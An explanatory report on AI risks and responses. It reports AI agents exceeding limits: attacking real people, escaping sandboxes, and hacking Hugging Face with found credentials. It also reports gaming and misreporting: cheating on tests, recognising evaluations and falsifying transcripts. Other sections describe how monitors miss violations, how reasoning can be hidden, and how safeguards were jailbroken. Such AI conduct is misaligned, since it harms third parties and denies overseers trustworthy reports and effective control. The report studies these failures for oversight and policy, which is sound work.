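# Technical, Governance and Personal Responses to AI Risk, and How the Public Is Asked to Take Part

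## What are the risks of AI, and what kinds of response are there?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software and machines that can do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Most current worry is about general-purpose AI, which can write text and computer code, produce pictures and speech, and increasingly act on a computer by itself, whereas older software did one job. Companies make these systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data. Developers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, so they cannot fully predict or control it. Risk mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For AI, these measures are usually technical work on the systems, rules for those who build and use them, or steps that individuals take themselves.

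### What could go wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and it recommends no particular policy, so it is a fairly neutral place to start.

Malicious use means using AI to do harm deliberately. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and making fake sexual images, most of which depict women and girls. AI systems can also find weaknesses in software. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real programs. The evidence on weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

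Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intends. Some are mundane, such as invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. The most extreme is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The main worry here is a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways alignment can fail. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers any better. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place.

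How much a failure like that matters depends on where the system runs and what it has permission to do. The coin-collector could not hurt anyone, but a similar error in a system that runs part of a power grid could hurt many people. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though the relevant abilities were improving. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so that judgement is a year old, and AI changes a lot in a year.

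Systemic risks are wider social harms that come from mass use of AI, and they can appear even when every system works as intended. Around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "exposed" to general-purpose AI, meaning that AI can do or assist with some of their tasks, not that the jobs will disappear. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The other systemic risk that Bengio and colleagues discuss at length is to human autonomy. People who rely on AI tools may think less critically and accept the tools' output without checking it.

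The categories overlap. A faked phone call is malicious use, but if such calls become so common that people stop trusting the telephone, the harm becomes systemic. The list is also narrower than many people's idea of AI risk. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves them to other bodies.

### Who acts, and what they change

Two things separate the three kinds of response: who does something, and what they alter by doing it.

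A technical measure changes an AI system, or the way people test, monitor or secure it. Engineers and researchers do this work, mostly inside AI companies. A governance measure is a law, agreement, standard or company rule that constrains those who build or use AI by changing what they may do or the consequences of doing it. Legislators, regulators, standards bodies and company boards make these measures. Personal action is what someone does as a citizen, worker, donor, user or family member, without holding office or running an AI company.

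That last heading is more useful when divided into three: self-protection, consumer choice and civic action. Self-protection reduces a person's own exposure to a harm, for example by checking who is really calling before sending money. Consumer choice means buying, refusing or dropping a product in the hope that sales will influence what the company does. Civic action aims to change rules or institutions through voting, protest or a letter to a representative. It works only through other people, since a letter succeeds only if an official adopts a governance measure.

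These kinds of response overlap. A law that requires companies to test their models is governance, but the testing is technical work. An engineer who reports a danger to her managers is taking personal action, and it is also civic action if she wants a rule changed rather than just one fault fixed.

The MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which researchers built from the bottom up, is a useful comparison for this division. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 distinct measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, then regrouped them until four categories and 23 subcategories held nearly all of them.

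| Category | Measures | Typical contents | Nearest kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing, staged release, monitoring after release | Technical and governance |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk committees, whistleblower protection, conditions for pausing | Governance |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Documentation, incident reports, appeals by users | Mostly governance |
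| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Securing models against theft, alignment, content filters | Technical |
| Unclassified | 16 (2%) | Safety culture, testimony to policymakers | Mixed |

The technical share is surprisingly small, given how much of the public discussion is about technical fixes. Only nine of the 831 measures concern alignment. But these are counts of items in documents, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking of importance or actual use. Two government publications, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the items, so a drafter's decision to list many separate measures can change the totals considerably. The researchers also did not assess whether any of the measures works.

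For a citizen, the bigger limitation is scope. The 13 documents mostly address organisations that develop or deploy frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Ordinary people appear mainly as those affected by what these organisations do. The subcategory closest to personal action is "user rights and recourse", with 19 measures from five documents. *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page for the project, gives examples including reporting channels, appeals and requests for an explanation, which people can use only if a company provides them. Whistleblowing also appears, but from the employer's side. No subcategory covers voting, protest or consumer boycotts, and "testimonies to policymakers", about the closest measure to a political act, is among the 16 leftovers.

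*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier draft of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's taxonomy, acknowledges that the team lacked an understanding of what other actors could do. It suggests studying corporate purchasers, regulators and people subject to someone else's use of AI, but does not mention voters among its examples. The taxonomy is therefore a good inventory of what to ask of a company, but it does not cover how an outsider might get the company to do it.

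### One case: a phone scam with a cloned voice

In May 2026 a California mother sent thousands of dollars to strangers after a call in what sounded like her daughter's voice, in distress. Duffy (2026) reports in *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise* that the mother rang her daughter only after paying, and the daughter, who was at work, answered straight away. The mother suspects that AI produced the voice. Scammers need only a few seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice, and they often take it from social media. They can also fake the number that shows on the screen. Some tools let them speak live in the cloned voice, so they can answer questions while posing as the daughter.

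The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million, of which investment scams made up more than $632 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*. CBS News' *AI scams in Georgia and South Florida* puts losses from distress scams that used AI, including cloned voices, at a little over $5 million, which is under 1% of the known losses. The FBI thinks its figures are too low because many victims never report. The cloned relative scam is a useful case here because every kind of response can address some part of it.

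A company that sells voice cloning can use technical safeguards such as limiting who gets access, filtering requests, and adding a watermark, a hidden signal that marks the audio as artificial. These should stop some casual fraud. They will not stop a skilled attacker, who can strip out the watermark, or anyone who uses an open-weight model, which people can download and alter to remove the safeguards. Detection software does not make up for these weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which detection tools did about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the usual test sets. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) points out that most detectors examine a recording after the event. Checking calls as they happen is still technically hard, and it would mean monitoring everybody's phone.

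Governance can reach people whom the software cannot. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The clone came from a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. The political consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million, and the phone company that carried them was fined $1 million. The smaller fine may be more useful, because it gives other phone companies a reason to care about what passes through their networks. But fines come after the harm and require an offender whom the authorities can find, and many scam operations are abroad. American authorities do pursue them. WMAR's *You’re on a hit list* describes an action against Southeast Asian scam centres in which they seized 500 fake investment websites and froze over $700 million in cryptocurrency. Neither fines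 nor seizures help someone during a scam call.

A mother who gets a call in her daughter's cloned voice will instinctively listen hard, but this is poor protection. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and tested the results on about 600 listeners. In one experiment, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different people who sounded alike. In the other experiment, listeners who knew that some voices were artificial correctly identified the clones 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study used strangers' voices and mostly short clips. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, but she is also frightened, unlike the listeners in the study.

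Practice does not clearly help people detect artificial speech. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make them better at telling it from real speech.

The better advice is to ignore how the voice sounds and either hang up and call the relative on a number you already have, or ask for a family code word agreed in advance. Both checks depend on something the scammer does not have, rather than on a voice, which can be copied. In the California case, calling back would have been enough. The reasoning is sound, but it is based on how the scam works, not on a measured fall in losses. The advice is also hard to follow in a panic, and one family's code word does not protect the next family on the scammer's list. Henry Ajder, a specialist in AI-generated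 media whom Duffy interviewed, thinks it is unfair to expect ordinary people to spot the fakes.

The other kinds of personal action fit the case less well. Consumer choice gives the victim almost no influence over the cloning company because she is not its customer. She could take civic action by pressing her representative to impose duties on phone companies and banks. If she succeeded, this would help later victims but would not recover her money.

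### What the three headings miss

Some of the most promising responses to phone scams don't fit the categories of technical, governance or personal response. FBI agents now call and email people who are being scammed to warn them, and an agent quoted by WMAR estimates that this prevented over $200 million in losses in 2025, across scams of all kinds. A bank that stops a payment to a scammer does something similar. These responses don't change an AI system or constrain the people who build or use one, and they aren't personal action.

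Some responses build societal resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For biological weapons, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences (resist); disease surveillance and quarantine limit an outbreak (absorb); stockpiled vaccines and medicines help end it (recover); and countries can strengthen international rules afterwards (adapt). Most of these measures are attractive because they don't depend on anyone having made the AI model safe, and they would work just as well if no AI had been involved.

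Resilience also shows why dividing responses by actor works badly. Hospitals, banks, schools, phone companies and local councils all build resilience, usually as part of other work. Some of what they need is a structural response, meaning a change to the rules, incentives or institutions within which everyone acts, but they also need things like backup copies and spare vaccine. Different services also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work.

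People disagree about how much weight to put on resilience, depending on what they expect of AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts their positions by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and organisational inertia. In one corner are people who think superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain, will overcome those obstacles. They include many heads of AI companies, as well as some of the industry's fiercest critics, who conclude that the main way to stay safe is to slow the technology down. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

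The three place themselves in the quadrant that takes both things seriously, where they find few others. They see alignment as one of many defences against AI risk, and resilience as the most neglected. This is partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case making models safe at the source or keeping them out of the wrong hands would not be enough.

The essay announces a new research organisation that will work in this quadrant, so its founders could be expected to find it neglected. Other work gives their view some support. A paper from RAND (2026), an American policy research organisation, proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy. Bengio and colleagues, who take no side on policy, call current efforts uneven and largely untested. The lack of testing suggests neglect, but it also weakens the case for resilience, since there is little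 concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. The case is also considerably weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and doubts that institutions could withstand it. Kapoor and colleagues are betting that human and organisational change will continue to set the pace.

### Why everyone can want a measure and nobody pay for it

Bengio and colleagues note that each party tends to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. This is a collective action problem, because each person's contribution is small and everyone shares the benefit whether or not they contributed.

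Suppose a new rule would be worth *b* to each of *N* people, and that campaigning for it would cost one of them *c* and raise its chance of success by *p*. Her own expected gain is *pb*, and the group's is *Npb*. There is a collective action problem whenever *c* is more than *pb* but less than *Npb*. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people would each gain $100, and one person's campaigning would cost her $50 and raise the chance of success by one in 100,000. Her expected gain is a tenth of a cent, while the group's is $1,000. If she counts only her own gain, she won't campaign, nor will anyone else who reasons the same way, and they will all end up worse off.

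Someone who cares about the other 999,999 has a good reason to act, unless *p* is so close to zero that even the larger sum is negligible. Consumer choice has the same structure, since a person who cancels a subscription loses a useful product while the company loses almost nothing. Self-protection mostly avoids the problem because a family that agrees on a code word keeps nearly all of the benefit.

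## What can technical work do about the risks?

A change to an AI model can protect everyone who uses it, and many people who don't, without any effort on their part, whereas a family code word protects only one family. Developers try to provide this protection through training, testing before release, interpretability (reading a model's internal workings), monitoring, safeguards against misuse, and security for the model itself. None of these is reliable, so developers use them together. If three safeguards each miss one problem in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If they share a weakness and all miss the same problems, one in ten still gets through. In the evidence from 2026, the failures often look related.

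### Training a model to behave

A new language model only predicts text, so developers train it further to act as a helpful assistant. In training on human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. In the usual version, if answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Once the predictions match people's choices reasonably well, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

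Having people compare answers is slow and expensive, so some developers also write down principles and have a model use them to criticise, revise and rank answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. A few experiments have let members of the public contribute principles.

Both kinds of training mainly address malfunctions, though they also teach models to refuse some harmful requests. The training can fail because the score is a stand-in for what people want, or because written principles don't settle an unusual case. A model can also learn to give the right answer without learning the right behaviour. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 carrying out an attack that nobody had asked for. The agents submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to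 press a human into approving it, although they did no real harm. AISI later recreated the situation, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model agreed that going ahead would be harmful when researchers asked, but still attacked when they let it continue. Telling it that the target was a real person did not lower the attack rate.

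### How training can reward cheating

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair faulty programs and gives it a point whenever a program passes a set of tests. A genuine attempt at a repair passes 40% of the time. The agent can also take a shortcut by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without fixing the fault. The shortcut passes 80% of the time. At first the agent tries it in one attempt out of 100, more or less by accident.

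For simplicity, suppose each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to the points it earns per attempt. The shortcut earns twice as many points as an honest repair, so the ratio of shortcuts to honest repairs doubles every round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Attempts that score a point | Programs actually repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40% | 40% |
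| 5 | 24% | 50% | 30% |
| 7 | 56% | 63% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 76% | 4% |

Anyone watching only the score would think the project was going very well. This can happen without the agent wanting to deceive anyone.

Suppose the company adds an inspector that catches 30% of shortcuts, and a caught shortcut scores zero. Shortcuts still earn an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 points per attempt, compared with 0.4 for honest work, so the cheating spreads. If the company also deducts a point for each shortcut caught, the average falls to 0.56 − 0.3 = 0.26, and honest work earns more.

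But this only works for cheating that the inspector can see. A subtler shortcut that the inspector catches 5% of the time would earn 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.71 points, so training would favour it over honest work. The penalty would also fail to keep an agent honest on impossible tasks, because an honest attempt earns nothing and even 0.26 points for cheating is an improvement.

AISI ran five leading AI models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and counted as cheating any action that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules. All five cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026)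 adds that stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones. AISI attributed the differences in cheating rates to how developers had trained and aligned each model.

That is fairly hopeful, because developers can change how they train their models. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports a newer comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which measured this kind of cheating at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such a wide gap suggests that developers can remove much of the problem. However, the comparison used only 25 scenarios, and a low rate may partly mean that the model recognised the test.

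### Testing before release

Evaluators want to know what a model can do and what it will do if left alone. To test ability, AISI built an imitation company network with good defences and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't prove that they could break into a well-defended company. It still shows that OpenAI needs good safeguards on these models, since many criminals can afford $168.

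AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Other AI models generated the surroundings, so nothing it did could reach a real target. The researchers asked it only to complete the exercise. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model made attacks outside the scope of the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The researchers had switched off the software that normally blocks such attacks to see what the model would attempt.

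Tests of this kind can reveal both misuse risks and malfunctions before the public encounters them. But they cover only the dangers someone thought to test for, and if a model fails at a task, that may only mean the evaluators gave it too little time or poor tools.

A newer difficulty is that models often recognise tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they might be in a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, but they can also mistake real situations for tests. Mythos 5, for example, justified attacking real people by wrongly concluding that they were simulated. OpenAI also found that the models most inclined to reason about how they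 were being tested heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). So evaluators can't assume that real behaviour is a bit worse than test behaviour and correct for it. OpenAI's answer is to combine fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that look for faults.

### Reading a model's internal workings

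Interpretability researchers try to understand a model without relying on its behaviour at all. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

One method is a probe. Researchers record a model's activations when it states something true and when it states something false, then fit a simple formula that separates the two sets and can be applied to new cases. Another method breaks the activations down into patterns that seem to match particular concepts. Researchers strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, because a pattern can accompany lying without contributing to it.

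Interpretability is attractive as a defence against loss of control because it could reveal misalignment that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. This is also the use for which the method is hardest to check. To build a probe for secret plotting, researchers need examples of it, and they mostly have to stage them, so the probe might learn to detect only staged plots. Researchers also understand only some of the patterns in a large model, so finding no misalignment is weak evidence that there is none. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning that models write down.

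### Watching a model at work

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the actions, the reasoning or both, and can block an action or alert a person if something looks wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring can catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and attempted misuse, including kinds that nobody tested for.

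Even a good monitor creates a lot of work. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest would produce 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, and a person or another AI system would have to check them.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what drives the model's actions, and sometimes it doesn't. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases on average. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that this way of counting is too harsh, because a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it.

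In December 2026, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The most detailed account outside AISI's own is *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less to examine if the model can do that much without writing. Recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

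AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. For earlier models, the figure was under 15%. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which AISI does not name, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts, so the rate did not rise with every new model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

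Giving a monitor more information can even make it worse at catching violations. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when given only the record of actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI does not explain why, or say how many records the comparison covered. One possibility is that a plausible explanation in the reasoning leads the monitor to overlook a violation. Another, raised by AISI, is that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other experiments have found that reading the reasoning helps, so companies need to measure how well each monitor works and can't assume that more text will improve it.

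Training can also damage this evidence. If developers penalise bad reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it, so OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. Anthropic has disclosed that it exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of training pressure quite a lot. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists this among several process failures.

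### Stopping misuse and theft

To guard against misuse, developers first train a model to refuse harmful requests. They then add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They can also restrict risky abilities to approved customers. These measures mostly address fraud, hacking and weapons.

AI models' safeguards have improved a lot. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. Yet the testers got around the safeguards of every system they tested. In May 2026, they took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the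 British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Six hours of expert work will deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group, which can also share a successful method with others.

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A thief who copies the file can remove the safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Companies limit which staff can access the weights, watch for large transfers of data, and require a second person to approve sensitive changes. A dishonest employee or a badly configured server can still defeat these precautions.

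Companies run thousands of AI agents on their own computers, so their security must now also contain those agents, in addition to keeping outsiders out.

### What the safeguards missed at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not allow a break-in. Over the following days, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety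 group.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents found they could leave messages through a shared internal service. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task started a message board to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted their flags and stopped, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

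So the agents looked for a way to fool a scorer that did not exist. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face login details on the open internet. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on the platform would show how the scoring worked. By the afternoon of July 11, they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one called the attack malicious and did not take part.

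This is the repair agent's problem on a far larger scale. Honest work on an impossible task earned nothing, so almost any chance of a passing score was worth pursuing. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong cited an estimate that 30% to 40% of the ExploitGym programs were impossible to break into as intended. Several wanted developers to stop using the test. Better test design would probably have helped a lot, but real jobs also include impossible tasks, and companies want agents that can fail at one without attacking anybody.

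Several safeguards failed at once. After training, the agents could recognise the attack as wrong, but most joined it. The sandboxes did not isolate them. Testing before release offered no protection, because the attack happened during a test, and the model mostly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The records were not entirely trustworthy either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined.

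Monitoring might have been the best chance of catching the attack, since the agents often wrote down their intentions quite plainly. But OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An internal team had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet during training in May, seven weeks before the break-in, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. A better monitor would not have made the company act on that earlier warning.

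The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the model mainly responsible for the incident. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the findings about the agents are stronger than any conclusion about why the company failed to stop them.

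### How safe is a well-protected model?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the fullest attempt so far to combine all these methods into one argument that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been discovered. It adds that monitoring and security should limit any remaining harm. Anthropic calls its protections "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so in the most dangerous case, where a model is severely misaligned throughout and nobody has noticed.

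Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

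Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Still, their reasoning matters more than their verdict, since a model that is safe mainly because it isn't very capable loses that safety as it improves. AISI's December findings concern some of the relevant abilities, such as solving hard problems without visible reasoning, and those abilities are growing. Neither METR nor AISI has shown that current models are plotting anything, but the evidence that they aren't is getting weaker.

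In November METR examined a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond people's ability to manage it. This time it had extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

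### Why technical methods need governance

Tests and alarms reduce risk only if someone has to act on them, for example by delaying a release. Companies have good reasons to use safeguards, including protecting their reputations and avoiding the damage from an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But careful testing takes time, a rival may skip it, and much of the benefit goes to other people, so companies will probably invest too little in it, as they do in resilience.

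Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can find problems in AI models but has little power to act on them. It has some of the best access to unreleased models of any public body, but Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that it cannot approve or ban them. It depends on voluntary agreements. In one recent round of tests, OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process full written reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has since listed the missing powers, including a legal right of access to models, independent checks on safety claims and the power to stop a dangerous system.

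The same problem affects investigations. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to be there would have less to worry about. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and have the worst investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Some laws already require testing or incident reports.

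Legal obligations are limited because a law can require a company to use a safety method that doesn't work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI wrote to the British prime minister in November 2026 that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If that is right, the most important rule may be one that lets someone block a release when the tests are inconclusive. A rule that only requires more tests would add paperwork without preventing the release.

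### What people outside the field can contribute

Very few people can do this work directly. The best evidence is in unreleased models and private records, and studying it takes money as well as skill. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. AISI has around 100 employees and £360 million of public money, but it still works at the companies' invitation. Independent researchers can do useful experiments on models with public weights, but they need technical training, and their results may not apply to the strongest private systems.

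Ordinary users play a small part in training when they rate a chatbot's answers, but one rating among millions changes almost nothing. Reporting a dangerous fault is more useful, provided the company requires someone to read the report.

Most other contributions are indirect, such as changing careers, donating to a research group, or taking civic action to give bodies like AISI more power. None of these requires an opinion about probes or reward models. A voter can reasonably ask whether anyone outside the company has checked a new model, and who could have stopped its release if the results had been bad.

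## What can laws, treaties and company rules do?

American law mostly lets AI companies decide whether their own models are safe enough to release. The main rules in force require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report certain incidents. The European Union has gone further, and some American and British politicians want to go further still. The consequences of ignoring existing rules vary widely.

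| Route | Main duty | Who bears it | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards | The company that wrote it | The company itself, unless a law makes it binding | Lost reputation, staff or customers |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
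| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Large frontier developers | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Companies that supply these models in the EU | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
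| Liability | Take reasonable care | Anyone whose carelessness could harm others | Courts, once somebody sues | Damages and court orders |
| US chip controls | Get a licence before supplying advanced chips to certain customers | Exporters and some data centres | US Commerce Department | Fines and prison |

### Promises that companies make

A safety framework is usually a set of promises that a company will add certain safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that the model has a certain dangerous ability. The company can revise its framework within a week, which no legislature can do. This lets it respond quickly to new evidence, but it also lets it change its promises because a rival is about to overtake it.

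On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

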